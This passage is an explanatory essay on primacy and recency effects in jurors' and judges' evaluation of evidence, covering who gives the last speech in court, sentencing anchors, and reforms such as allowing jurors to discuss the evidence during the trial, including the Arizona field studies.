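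The gap between the two final beliefs is 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6. With full sensitivity, the gap equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief, so two items of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of 0.04. If both items point the same way, there is no gap. A juror who starts at 0.5 and hears items of +0.6 and +0.2 ends at 0.84 in either order.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. Participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The recency effect remained after training meant to help them understand the task.

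The model describes people's errors and is not a guide to weighing evidence. By Bayes' rule, a juror who is 99% sure of guilt and then hears the alibi should still be 96% sure. In the model, with full sensitivity, the same juror drops to 40%.

### What the model predicts for different tasks

The equation produces recency if people apply it after every item. According to Hogarth and Einhorn, people who give only one judgment at the end may instead form an impression from the first evidence and make a single adjustment for everything else. If that adjustment is too small, the early evidence has too much influence, which is primacy. The model's predictions for mixed evidence therefore depend on whether people judge step by step or only at the end (the response mode).

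| Task | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

A task is complex if each item contains a lot of information or the material is unfamiliar. Qiao and Lagnado explain that, in Hogarth and Einhorn's view, people cannot easily remember such evidence and combine it at the end, so they update their judgement as they go, even though nobody has asked them to. This produces recency. In a long series, people gradually pay less attention to each new item, which favours the early ones.

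Most mock trials are short and complex, so the model correctly predicts that most of them will show recency. It fits Stone's and D. C. Pennington's results less well.

### Testing the two response modes

Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked some participants to estimate the probability of guilt after each piece of evidence and others only at the end. Engel and colleagues report that those asked after each piece always showed recency, while those asked only at the end showed it only if they had received background information about the case. The background may have given them an opinion to adjust or made the task more complex.

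Qiao and Lagnado tested both response modes with their Sally Clark case. In Study 1, 81 people responded after every item, and 78 people (the end-of-sequence group) responded after each side's full set. If Hogarth and Einhorn were right about complex tasks, both groups would show recency. But the order of the two sides should matter little to the end-of-sequence group if they built a story from the evidence as a whole.

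Only the step-by-step group showed a reliable order effect, with guilt ratings 19 points higher when the prosecution's evidence came last.

In Study 2, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a whole. The probability of guilt was 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, which was not a significant difference (p = .280). Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from processing the later evidence step by step, not just from its late position. If freshness in memory were enough to produce recency, the second side's evidence should have had the same advantage as in Study 1.

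These results don't show that the effect disappears when people judge evidence as a whole. The gap in Study 2 was about 5 points toward recency, and the test statistics from Study 1 imply a similar gap in the end-of-sequence group. Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so neither study can rule out an effect as large as the 10 points that Maegherman and colleagues found among law students.

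The evidence that response mode made the difference is also weaker than it looks. Qiao and Lagnado report a significant interaction between order, response mode and stage of the case (p = .005), but that test includes the halfway ratings. A rough comparison of the final gaps alone, 19 points against 5, is borderline significant.

### How can people follow Bayes' rule and still show recency?

The step-by-step group stayed fairly close to Qiao and Lagnado's Bayesian predictions, but it was also the group with the clear order effect, which seems inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

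The explanation is that the researchers started each prediction from the participant's previous rating and used the participant's own judgment of the new item's strength. If a participant thinks the alibi is stronger when it comes last, the prediction changes too. So the arithmetic can be right at every step even if the perceived strength of the evidence depends on its position.

Because each prediction starts from the participant's last rating, a two-point error at one step doesn't carry over into the next comparison. Several such errors in the same direction could also add up unnoticed to a sizeable gap by the end.

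In Study 2, people's final ratings in both orders were closer to the side they heard last than their own estimates implied. Those who heard the defence last put the probability of guilt at 55%, when their estimates implied 70%. Those who heard the prosecution last put it at 61%, when their estimates implied 49%, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .067). If people had followed their estimates, the result would have been a large primacy effect.

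The estimates may be the less trustworthy measure, because participants had to judge four pieces of evidence together, which Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge is difficult. Someone who underestimates the combined strength of the four pieces will appear to overreact to them. The same problem affects the end-of-sequence group in Study 1, which also departed from the predictions when the defence came last.

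### Does a halfway judgment matter?

The end-of-sequence group in Study 1 gave two judgments, one after each side's evidence, because the Bayesian calculation required a starting belief for the second set. The halfway judgment should have encouraged recency, since participants could treat each set as one large item and adjust their belief twice. This makes the group's weak order effect harder to explain with the belief-adjustment model.

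Other studies conflict on the effect of a halfway judgment. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked each participant to rate three cases only at the end and three others both halfway through and at the end. The extra rating made the recency effect significantly larger (p = .004). The researchers connect this result to quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not its physics. In such models, answering a question changes a person's state of mind, so they evaluate the next piece of evidence from a different starting point. The belief-adjustment model can explain the result more simply, because a halfway rating turns one judgment into two steps.

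After half the evidence, Engel and colleagues asked some of their participants which verdict they were leaning towards. Recency appeared in both of their experiments (221 and 332 participants), whether or not people had stated a leaning. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked for a rating on a ten-point scale instead, but it's unclear why that difference should matter.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* repeated the rating experiment with two AI models. Asking GPT-4o to rate guilt halfway through the evidence raised its final guilt rating in both orders. Asking GPT-5.2 to do this raised its final rating only when the incriminating evidence came last. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its final judgment increased its order effect, so asking a model to reason more carefully doesn't necessarily reduce order effects.

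### When do the delays occur?

According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, Miller and Campbell (1959) edited the transcript of a damages case over a defective vaporizer to put all the plaintiff's material in one block and all the defendant's in another. Some people heard the blocks back to back and others heard them a week apart. Within each group, some gave a judgment immediately after the second block and others a week later.

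Miller and Campbell's explanation was that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each side's influence starts at 100 and drops to 85 while people listen to the other side, to 40 after a week, and to 33 after two weeks. The side that goes first also gets a 20% bonus.

| Timing | First side's influence | Second side's influence | Result of the experiment |
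|---|---|---|---|
| Back to back, immediate judgment | 102 | 100 | Neither effect |
| Back to back, judgment a week later | 48 | 40 | Primacy |
| A week apart, immediate judgment | 48 | 100 | Recency |
| A week apart, judgment a week later | 40 | 40 | Neither effect |

Forgetting alone would always favour the second side, if only slightly, so the explanation can't account for primacy without the bonus. The experiment doesn't show what causes the bonus. People might listen more attentively at the start, or an early leaning might affect how they take in the second block.

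D. C. Pennington's results fit this pattern fairly well, because primacy changed to recency when a night separated the two sides' evidence. But one night is much shorter than a week, and the belief-adjustment equation has no term for time.

### Who is listening?

Some people may be more open to early argument and others to late argument. In *Juror Interpretations of Ambiguous Evidence*, Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) showed mock jurors a 45-minute tape of a murder suspect's interrogation that could support either side. The jurors received the prosecution's or the defence's interpretation either before or after the tape. Engel and colleagues report that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, were influenced more by an interpretation that came before the tape, while people low in need for cognition were influenced more by one that came after.

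A plausible reason is that keen thinkers use the first interpretation to make sense of the tape as they watch. Others may think about the tape less carefully and accept whatever explanation they hear at the end. If so, careful thought doesn't generally protect against order effects, since it may only make a person more open to the first speaker. But Kassin and colleagues varied whether a lawyer's interpretation came before or after the same evidence, so their result may not apply when the order of the evidence itself changes.

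### How well do these conditions predict the effect?

The most dependable prediction is that people who judge conflicting evidence item by item will show recency. Furnham, Kerstholt and Jackson, and Qiao and Lagnado all found this effect, and the belief-adjustment model explains it.

Predictions for a single judgment at the end are much weaker. Costabile and Klein found recency, as did Engel and colleagues, while Qiao and Lagnado found little or no effect. Response mode also doesn't explain the older primacy results. Stone's mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case, which should have encouraged recency, but they still favoured the side that went first.

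Task complexity doesn't settle why some experiments find primacy and others recency, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Qiao and Lagnado's task met Hogarth and Einhorn's definition of complex, but when the end-of-sequence group didn't show the predicted recency, Qiao and Lagnado suggested that the task might not have been complex enough. Unless researchers can say in advance how complex a task is, almost any result will fit Hogarth and Einhorn's model.

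The evidence on delay supports a clearer prediction, that a gap between the two sides favours the later one and a gap before the verdict reduces that advantage. This prediction is based largely on one old experiment about a vaporizer, with some support from D. C. Pennington's study with an overnight recess. The evidence that need for cognition reverses the direction of the effect is even weaker.

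In a real trial, jurors hear a long series of testimony and exhibits, give one verdict and often wait before giving it. Each of these conditions could weaken recency or even produce primacy, and no experiment here combined all three.

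## Does speaking last in court help?

The defence usually presents its evidence after the prosecution, so the defendant should benefit if later evidence counts for more. But the prosecutor makes the last speech in most American criminal trials, while the defence does in Germany and England. Researchers have studied the order of evidence far more than the order of speeches.

### Who speaks last, and why?

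In American federal courts, the prosecutor argues first, the defence replies, and the prosecutor then gives a rebuttal. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 29.1* (2015), the prosecutor goes first because the drafters thought that defendants should know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether and how to reply. The usual justification for the rebuttal is that the side with the burden of proof should have the last chance to meet it. *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?*, by the law professor John Mitchell, records another argument, from the 1950s, that a defendant can appeal if the prosecutor says something improper in the last speech, but the prosecution would have no remedy if the defence did.

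Section 258 of the *German Code of Criminal Procedure* (2024) gives the last word to the defendant. Engel and colleagues explain that the courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. If the prosecutor responds to the defence's closing argument, the defence lawyer may speak again, and the prosecutor may not answer. The German Federal Court of Justice has reasoned that the defendant should have the last chance to influence the court. Stoll (2018) notes that the defendant also speaks last in Switzerland.

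In England, rule 25.9 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) lets the defendant make the final representations before the verdict. The rule had the same number and subject in the 2020 set. Acts of 1865 and 1898 also restrict when an English prosecutor may make a closing speech without the court's permission. Like the German rule, letting the defendant speak last fits the principle that courts should resolve doubts in the defendant's favour.

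Mitchell objects that the burden of proof is a poor reason for giving American prosecutors a rebuttal. American criminal procedure deliberately favours the defendant, even if some guilty people are acquitted as a result. The heavy burden of proof is one way it does this, so giving the prosecutor an extra speech to help meet that burden works against its purpose. Some states have also let the defence speak last. Florida allowed this when the defendant called no witnesses other than himself. Minnesota once allowed it in every case but later gave the prosecution a rebuttal.

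In 2020 a member of the public sent Mitchell's article to the federal Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules and asked it to abolish the rebuttal. The committee's *Minutes* (2021) record that it declined. One of its advisers pointed out that more than half of the federal appeal circuits bar prosecutors from raising new topics in rebuttal, and that some judges let the defence respond if they do so anyway. A Justice Department official argued that the burden of proof justifies the rebuttal. A judge saw no clear difference between abolishing it and abolishing reply arguments in civil cases and appeals.

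### What can the last speaker gain?

Speaking last could help for three reasons. Listeners may give the last speech more weight because it is recent. The speaker may make claims that the other side gets no chance to answer. The speaker can also tailor the speech to the opponent's full argument, as Holbrook noted.

Court rules can limit unanswered claims without making the prosecutor's last speech any less recent. A ban on new topics in rebuttal does this. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 29.1* addresses the same problem by requiring the state's first closing argument to cover its entire theory. Other rulings protect the defence's chance to hear the prosecution's argument before replying. Justia's *United States v. Smith* (2020) describes a drug case in which the trial judge let prosecutors skip their first closing argument and keep their rebuttal. The appeal court ruled this an error because it made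 the prosecution's arguments harder for the defendant to answer, but it upheld the conviction.

Separating the three sources would also take different experiments. If a researcher writes both speeches in advance and swaps their order, neither speaker can adapt to the other, so the comparison mainly detects recency. To measure the value of hearing the opponent first, the researcher would need to have some speakers prepare their arguments before hearing the other side and others after. To detect the effect of unanswered claims, the researcher would need to give the other side a further reply in some trials but not others.

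### Does late evidence help the defendant?

Engel and colleagues asked whether the difference between American and German practice matters. They reordered the evidence without changing its content, so their experiments could detect recency but not the other two advantages.

Participants went online to read a version of the theft case behind the invented network, with its eyewitness, repaid loan and alibi. The accused, Hans H., was one of only eight people who could open the office safe. His alibi came from a manager who had seen him at a school 46 minutes after the theft. The journey there normally took 45 to 50 minutes. Each item of evidence appeared once, with a short comment from the prosecution or the defence on what it showed.

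The first study had 221 participants. Some saw all the main incriminating items first and the exonerating items later, while others saw the two kinds in roughly alternating order. Midway through, about half the participants stated which verdict they leaned towards. Among those who did not state a leaning, the average rated probability of guilt was 52% when the exonerating evidence came late and 64% when the evidence alternated. Among those who did, the figures were 57% and 64%. Overall, order significantly affected these ratings (p = .01) but not verdicts (p = .21).

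Engel and colleagues argue that order still affected verdicts indirectly, because it changed participants' ratings of the probability of guilt, which predicted their verdicts. But participants gave their verdicts before these ratings, so some may have chosen a rating to fit their verdict.

The first study also didn't quite test who came last, because both versions ended with Hans's explanation of the loan, followed by the same ambiguous testimony from a colleague. The groups differed in how much of the defence evidence came late.

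The second study, with 332 participants, added a version with the exonerating evidence first and the incriminating evidence last. The table gives the results implied by the researchers' regressions.

| Order of evidence | Convicted (no leaning stated) | Convicted (leaning stated) | Probability of guilt (no leaning stated) | Probability of guilt (leaning stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 28% | 33% | 54% | 53% |
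| Alternating | 41% | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| Exonerating, then incriminating | 55% | 58% | 69% | 64% |

Hearing the incriminating evidence last, rather than the exonerating evidence, raised the conviction rate by 25 to 27 percentage points (p = .0002). This is clear evidence of a recency effect in verdicts, which Maegherman and colleagues did not find among law students. However, order and leaning together explained only about 4% of the variation in the probability ratings.

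Stating a leaning made no significant difference to the recency effect. The gap in probability ratings between the two extreme orders was 15 points without a stated leaning and 11 points with one. The margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 14 points, so stating a leaning could still moderately strengthen or weaken the recency effect.

After seeing only incriminating evidence, 61% of those asked leaned towards conviction, compared with 27% after mixed evidence and 12% after only exonerating evidence. By the end, this ranking had reversed, and the people who had started with the incriminating evidence gave the lowest average probability of guilt. Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias in a provisional judgment, so courts need not worry much about judges or jurors forming one. This is too reassuring, because although people should change their opinions once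 they hear the other side, these participants changed theirs so much that the order of the evidence still affected their verdicts.

Those who had leaned towards guilt also finished 24 points higher than others who had seen the evidence in the same order. Their leaning may have affected how they interpreted the rest of the case, or they may have been more willing to convict from the start.

### Did coherence shifts cause the recency effect?

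The researchers also looked for coherence shifts by comparing ratings made before the case with ratings made after the verdict, as Holyoak and Simon had done. On average, ratings moved towards the chosen verdict by 0.42 points in the first study and 0.57 in the second, or about 4% and 5% of the scale.

These shifts were about the same size in every order, whether or not people had stated a leaning. *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020), the published version of the research, reports that coherence shifts did not explain the effect of order. People reinterpreted the evidence to suit their verdict, but something else gave the later evidence its advantage. The researchers suggest revising coherence-based models, which typically predict primacy, to give recency more weight.

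Engel and colleagues argue from these results that the defendant should have the last word if the law wants to prevent false convictions. But they calculated that the evidence against Hans implied a probability of guilt above 99.9%, and putting the defence evidence last moved the average rating further from that figure. Their argument depends on the view that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

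It also depends on applying a result about evidence to closing speeches. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that jurors hear closing arguments after a long trial, which may weaken any effect of order. American defendants present their evidence after the prosecution, so they should already have the benefit found in these experiments, though the prosecutor's rebuttal might cancel it.

### Can hearing the prosecutor first hurt the defence?

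Sentencing better shows what happens when one lawyer can respond to another. In many Western countries, the prosecutor recommends a sentence, then the defence lawyer recommends another, and the judge decides. The defence speaks last, but it has just heard the prosecutor's recommendation.

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a judge in a rape case who has about an hour to decide on a sentence using witness statements, expert opinions and the penal code. Anchoring is the tendency for a numerical judgment like this to move towards a number the person has already considered, so a judge who hears the prosecutor demand 36 months will tend to choose a longer sentence than if the demand had been 24. Anchoring is hard to avoid, and in a 1996 study by Wilson, Houston, Etling and Brekke, even forewarned people seemed unable to correct for it.

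Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, found that defence lawyers moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, which made them less able to counterbalance it. The demand therefore affected the judge both directly and through the defence's recommendation.

As an invented example, suppose the defence lawyer always asks for six months plus a third of the prosecutor's demand, and the judge chooses the midpoint. If the prosecutor asks for 24 months, the defence asks for 14 and the sentence is 19. If the prosecutor asks for 36, the defence asks for 18 and the sentence is 27. The prosecutor's extra 12 months add eight months to the sentence. Six come directly from the judge's averaging, and two come from the defence's higher request.

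Hearing the opponent first can therefore be a disadvantage as well as an advantage. In a later review, Englich reports that defence lawyers seem unaware that hearing the prosecutor first influences them, and that expertise doesn't reduce the effect. She suggests that defendants might do better if the defence made its final case before the prosecutor did.

That would have its own drawbacks. The defence would lose its chance to answer the prosecutor's reasons for a severe sentence, and the prosecutor could respond to the defence's recommendation. Recommending a higher sentence may also be good tactics for the defence if the judge would dismiss a very low one as unrealistic beside the prosecutor's.

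*Combined anchoring* reports a preregistered experiment on a related question, whether the first or the second demand has more influence on the person deciding. It randomly assigned 475 German law students to six conditions to test for primacy, recency, or a combined anchor, in which the two demands balance out and order makes no difference. The results favoured the combined anchor, with both demands influencing the decision. This suggests that the defence gains little from having its number heard last, so recency alone may not make up for the influence of the prosecutor's demand.

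These results apply most directly to sentencing and other decisions that require a number. In a verdict of guilty or not guilty, there is no number for the defence to move towards. A defence lawyer arguing about guilt might make a similar mistake by following the prosecutor's choice of topics, but the sentencing studies did not test this.

### What about the closing speeches themselves?

Mitchell describes two experiments from the late 1960s that came closer to testing closing speeches. Participants read a prosecution argument and a defence argument of equal length and strength, and the one they read second had the advantage. In Wallace and Wilson's experiment, this happened in all ten comparisons.

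However, the participants learned about the case only from the arguments, so the experiments may have shown another recency effect for evidence. They also compared two full arguments, whereas a prosecutor's rebuttal is a short third speech by a side that has already spoken.

Mitchell considers a theory that might explain the advantage of going second. In this theory, people change their opinions more when a speaker asks for a bigger change, which helps the second speaker because the first has moved the audience further away. The theory predicts no clear advantage for either side when the prosecutor speaks both first and last. The prosecutor first asks jurors to move towards guilt, the defence then asks them to move all the way back, and the rebuttal asks for an equally large move back to guilt.

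The findings on delay also suggest that any recency effect from closing speeches would be weak and brief, because the speeches follow one another closely and deliberation comes before the verdict. Mitchell still believes that the last word helps, but he accepts that research on order effects cannot support this. He finds the story model more useful, because the last speaker has the final chance to influence the story that jurors take into deliberation.

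Interviews with jurors suggest that closing arguments change a few minds. The sociologist Bettyruth Walter watched the closing arguments in 66 trials and interviewed 223 jurors. According to Mitchell, 88% thought the arguments were important, but only 14% said the prosecution's had changed their opinion and 10% said the defence's had. In two other studies, the figures were 5% for the prosecution and 7% for the defence. Mitchell adds the two sides' percentages and concludes that closing arguments could change the opinions of one to three jurors in twelve.

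This may be too high, because some jurors could have changed their minds after both speeches. It may also be too low, because judges tell jurors that arguments are not evidence, so jurors could be reluctant to admit that a speech persuaded them. Either way, the figures don't show how much of the change came from the rebuttal or from speaking last.

The prosecutor's rebuttal may well help in a close case, but these studies don't show how much. A misleading point can influence jurors because nobody has corrected it, even if there is no recency effect, and a judge can fix that by letting the defence reply. To measure the rest of the advantage, researchers could show mock jurors the same full trial with a rebuttal, without one, and with a rebuttal that the defence then answers. Minnesota's rule change might offer some evidence from real trials, if records allow a comparison of conviction rates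 before and after. Even then, the comparison could be skewed if prosecutors changed which cases they took to trial once they knew they would have the last word.

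## Which trial procedures keep jurors from settling on a story too early?

Courts rarely change which side speaks first or last, but some have changed what jurors may do between the opening statements and the verdict. Judges can warn jurors to keep an open mind, explain the law earlier than usual, or let them take notes, ask witnesses questions and discuss the evidence during the trial.

Most of these procedures are meant to help jurors remember and understand the case. They don't necessarily keep jurors from deciding early, since a juror can remember every witness accurately and still have chosen a story before the defence calls anyone. Preventing early decisions also wouldn't remove order effects. In most experiments, late evidence counts for more, so a procedure that weakens the first story may make jurors easier for the last speaker to persuade.

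### Warnings to keep an open mind

Judges routinely tell jurors not to make up their minds until the end of the trial. Arizona judges call it "unfair and unwise" to reach a decision before hearing the whole case (quoted in *Speaking rights*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002). In terms of the story model, judges are asking jurors to put off accepting a story without telling them how.

*Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (Lawson, 1968) reviews research on first impressions and concludes that primacy occurs only under certain conditions. According to Temple Law School, one study Lawson found had some success reducing primacy by warning people that a first impression could sway them too much.

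Later results are less encouraging. Most of Carlson and Russo's participants showed predecisional distortion even though they had watched a court video warning against hasty conclusions. Because all of them watched the video, the experiment doesn't show whether it reduced the distortion. Costabile and Klein found a recency effect even though they had told their mock jurors to withhold judgment. Jurors can withhold judgment until the end and still give too much weight to the last witness.

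Warnings may do little because people don't notice the problem. Someone who misremembers their original opinion, as Holyoak and Simon's students did, has no reason to think the warning applies to them.

### Explaining the law before the evidence

Jurors usually hear the legal definitions after the evidence, when they have already built a story. With pre-instruction, the judge explains the legal issues in the case at the start. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* (2018) describes trials without it. Scottish jurors get brief directions on general matters such as the burden of proof, and then the first witness testifies, with no opening speeches. Jurors have the indictment and notice of any special defence, but nothing else to help them see how a piece of evidence fits into the case, which may affect how closely they attend to it and how well they remember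 it.

Pre-instruction lets jurors learn about the possible verdicts before they build a story. In the Johnson case, a juror who knew from the start that self-defence might depend on whether Johnson could escape would listen for where he was standing when Caldwell hit him. A juror who learned this only after the evidence would have to recall the detail, and might not have thought it worth remembering.

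For *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (2003), Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues recorded 50 civil juries in Tucson, Arizona. In two of the trials, both over road accidents, jurors seemed to think that the injured plaintiff could win nothing unless the defendant was entirely to blame. One juror suggested that since both drivers were responsible, "why don't we just send them home?" The jurors did not learn that they could divide the blame until the closing arguments and the judge's final instructions. Both juries found for the defendant, although the judge in each case would have divided the blame and awarded the plaintiff some damages. In two other trials, the lawyers explained in their opening statements that the jury might have to divide the blame, and both juries did so.

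The four trials suggest how early instruction could help, though they can't prove that it made the difference. Jurors who have a reasonable account of an accident may still draw the wrong legal conclusion from it, then spend days assuming that conclusion is right.

Experimenters have also compared instructing jurors before the evidence with instructing them after it. The Scottish Government's review includes a 1993 experiment by ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, who varied the timing of the instruction and how technical the evidence was in a civil trial. But the review is about memory and understanding. Testing whether pre-instruction reduces order effects would require varying both the timing of the instruction and which side goes first.

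Pre-instruction could even strengthen the first side's story. A legal definition of murder lists what the prosecution must prove, and the prosecution's witnesses testify right after jurors hear it. Jurors could tick off each element as they listen. A judge could reduce this risk by explaining the possible defences at the same time, so that jurors also know what a rival story would need.

### Taking notes and asking questions

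Taking notes helps jurors remember details that don't yet fit into a story. *The impact of individual differences on jurors’ note taking during trials* cites evidence that note-taking improves jurors' memory, and that jurors who forget incriminating evidence are less likely to convict. Jurors remember about as much whether or not they can look at their notes during a memory test, so the benefit may come from writing them.

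Taking notes on the early evidence might reduce the recency effect if, as Costabile and Klein suggested, late evidence counts for more partly because jurors remember it more easily. But better memory may not be enough, because in Pennington and Hastie's 1992 experiment the ease of building a story changed verdicts without affecting memory. Notes may also be selective, since a juror who already suspects the defendant may write down only the incriminating parts of an answer.

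Written questions let jurors ask about gaps in the story. In the Arizona trials, the judge asked jurors after a witness testified whether they had any questions. Jurors wrote their questions down, and the witness answered those the judge considered proper. Diamond and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 juries submitted at least one question. Seven juries heard the most complex trials that allowed jurors to discuss the evidence. They submitted an average of 35 questions each, and witnesses answered about 31 of them.

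Many of these questions were about a missing step in the events or a doubtful cause. One juror asked why the plaintiff had waited six months to see a doctor, and another asked whether a second passenger in the car wouldn't also have been hurt. Jurors who can't ask questions may invent the answers, as they often did in the interviews from Alaska. Letting them ask could replace some of these inventions with evidence.

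However, jurors' questions don't always get answered. The judge wouldn't let the doctor answer the question about the six-month wait because it was more suitable for another witness. By the time a juror notices a gap, the right witness may have left. A juror's current story also affects which gaps they notice, so someone who believes the plaintiff is lying may ask only questions that could expose the lie. Every Arizona jury in the study could submit questions, so the recordings show how jurors used them but not whether asking questions delayed their decisions.

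### Summaries during the trial

In a long trial, a lawyer may have to wait weeks before explaining how the evidence fits together. Interim summations let lawyers address the jury partway through. The psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman suggested in 1988 that these might reduce bias from the order of evidence, according to *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015). The defence could use one to offer an innocent explanation of the prosecution's evidence while jurors still remember it well.

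This suggestion did not come from an experiment, and there is some reason to expect side effects. Jurors who revise their opinion after every summary might behave like Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step group, which showed a recency effect. The prosecution could also use its first summary to turn scattered testimony into a finished story before the defence has called a witness.

Spottswood, a law professor, would make larger changes. In a jury trial, the judge would replace the two sides' opening statements with a neutral "statement of the dispute". The judge would also propose an order for the witnesses, with neutral ones first and strongly partisan ones later, instead of having one side present its whole case before the other. The lawyers would still question and cross-examine witnesses, and they could agree on a different order.

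Spottswood wants to delay the point at which jurors form a working theory, because he expects real trials to favour whichever side goes first. He cites an experiment by Pyszczynski and Wrightsman that found primacy effects when the opening statements varied and the evidence stayed the same. He accepts that recency effects can appear when people must decide immediately after a lot of difficult evidence, but notes that jurors usually have a pause before they decide.

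The experimental evidence for recency weakens Spottswood's case. His proposal would also put the most partisan witnesses late in the trial, where recency could favor whichever of them came last. Mixing the two sides' witnesses may keep jurors undecided for longer without making the order irrelevant, as happened when Maegherman and colleagues alternated the evidence. Spottswood recommends trying the idea in a few federal courts first, partly because lawyers might raise costs by objecting to the proposed order.

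### Should jurors talk before they have heard everything?

American courts have traditionally forbidden jurors to discuss a case, even with one another, until deliberation begins. In 1995 Arizona's Supreme Court changed this rule for civil trials, though a court committee had recommended changing it for criminal trials too. Civil jurors could then discuss the evidence during breaks if they were all present in the jury room and reserved judgment on the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, Colorado, Indiana, Maryland, Michigan and the District of Columbia had also relaxed the ban by 2018.

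Supporters of letting jurors discuss evidence during the trial point out that jurors interpret it as they hear it, whatever the judge tells them. A juror who mishears a date on Monday may misread later evidence because of it. If jurors can talk that afternoon, somebody will probably correct the mistake while they all remember the testimony. Hearing that others understood a witness differently could also make a juror less sure of an early story.

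Opponents worry that jurors will start discussing the case after hearing mostly from the plaintiff and before learning the law. A juror who announces an opinion may feel bound to defend it, and a forceful juror could win over the rest before the defence has called a witness. Jurors who adopt the same view early may have little to argue about in deliberation.

Diamond and colleagues reply that by this stage the defence has usually made an opening statement and cross-examined the plaintiff's witnesses, so early discussion might well go against the plaintiff. They also point out that jurors may form opinions early even if they never discuss the case.

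The two sides disagree mainly about whether saying an opinion aloud makes it harder to give up. Engel and colleagues found that stating a leaning midway did not significantly change the recency effect. But their participants stated it in an online questionnaire, where nobody would remind them of it later.

### The Arizona field experiment

Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman tested the reform in real trials. From June 1997 to January 1998, courts in four Arizona counties randomly assigned civil jury trials to allow or forbid discussion. The researchers got usable questionnaires from 161 trials, 85 with discussion allowed and 76 without. They asked jurors when they had started leaning towards one side. The table combines some of the stages jurors could choose from.

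| When jurors began to lean | Discussion allowed | Discussion forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of the plaintiff's evidence | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| During the defendant's evidence | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| During closing arguments or the judge's instructions | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| During discussions before deliberation | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| During final deliberation | 20.9% | 22.7% |

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found no clear evidence that letting jurors discuss the case led them to decide earlier. About a third of jurors said they were already leaning toward one side before the defendant presented any evidence, whether or not they could discuss the case, and both groups reported changing their minds about equally often.

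That conclusion depends on jurors remembering when their opinions formed, and some of their answers are inconsistent. Among jurors forbidden to discuss the case before deliberation, 21.9% said they had changed direction during such discussions, almost the same as the 21.4% among jurors allowed to discuss it. Yet only 14% of the jurors under the ban admitted talking to other jurors about the case. Many of them probably confused these discussions with the final deliberation, so their answers are a poor guide to when they formed their opinions.

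The experiment also compared juries that were allowed to discuss the evidence with juries that were told not to, but neither instruction fully controlled what jurors did. Of the juries allowed to discuss the evidence, 31% reported that they hadn't. Some had few breaks, and some jurors didn't believe the judge had allowed it. If discussion does cause early decisions, including these juries would make the effect look smaller.

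Allowing discussion didn't measurably improve accuracy either. The verdict agreed with the judge's view of the evidence in 82% of trials that allowed discussion and 86% of those that didn't, which is not a significant difference. Of the jurors who held discussions, 81% thought it improved understanding, but 55% of lawyers thought it encouraged premature decisions.

### What the recordings showed

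Diamond and colleagues avoided the problem of faulty memory by filming what jurors said during breaks. Of their 50 juries, 37 were allowed to discuss the evidence and 13 were not. The main comparison is between 28 and 12 of these juries, because the researchers left out eight unusually complex cases, most of which had not been randomly assigned, and two juries had no recorded breaks. Only 22% of otherwise eligible trials took part, mainly because lawyers or their clients refused.

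The discussions did correct mistakes. In five of the longest and most complicated trials, the researchers compared what jurors told one another about the testimony with the trial record. Across the five trials, 216 of 244 exchanges about facts ended with the right answer and only one with a clear error. Most of the rest went unanswered or could not be checked. Jurors who could discuss the evidence also found expert testimony easier to understand, rating it 5.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.65 for jurors who could not.

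This is good evidence that jurors correct errors early, but deliberation after the trial might have corrected most of those errors anyway. The Scottish Government's review describes an experiment by Ellsworth in which 18 twelve-person mock juries watched a filmed homicide trial and then deliberated for up to an hour. No jury finished with a mistaken view of an important fact. The added benefit of early discussion would therefore be to stop a mistake from affecting how jurors interpret later evidence, which the recordings don't measure.

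In the same five trials, 64% of the exchanges in which jurors sought information or disagreed were about what to infer from undisputed evidence, such as whether a witness was honest, rather than about facts. Jurors build their stories from these inferences, which they can't check against a trial record.

Many jurors went further and gave opinions on the verdict, although the judge had told them not to. Diamond and colleagues counted 201 such statements, spread over 22 of the 35 juries that had a chance to talk. The juries forbidden to discuss the case made none, apart from one that started early because a court officer mistakenly said it could. There were only 31 reminders to keep an open mind, and ten of the 22 juries heard none.

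These statements didn't follow the pattern critics had predicted. Of the 135 statements about who should win, 89 favoured the defendant, 34 favoured the plaintiff and 12 blamed both. About four-fifths of all verdict statements came after at least one defence witness had testified. Plaintiffs won 64% of the trials in the discussion group and 67% in the other group, but the second group had only 12 trials, so even a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

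Speaking early also didn't always commit a juror to an opinion. In 11 of the 20 juries where the researchers could check, at least one person's final vote differed from an opinion they had given during the trial. But we can't tell from this how many opinions would have changed if nobody had spoken.

A comparison with the judges' own views of the cases gives more reason for concern.

| Verdict statements before deliberation | Juries | Judge would have found for the other side |
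|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 |
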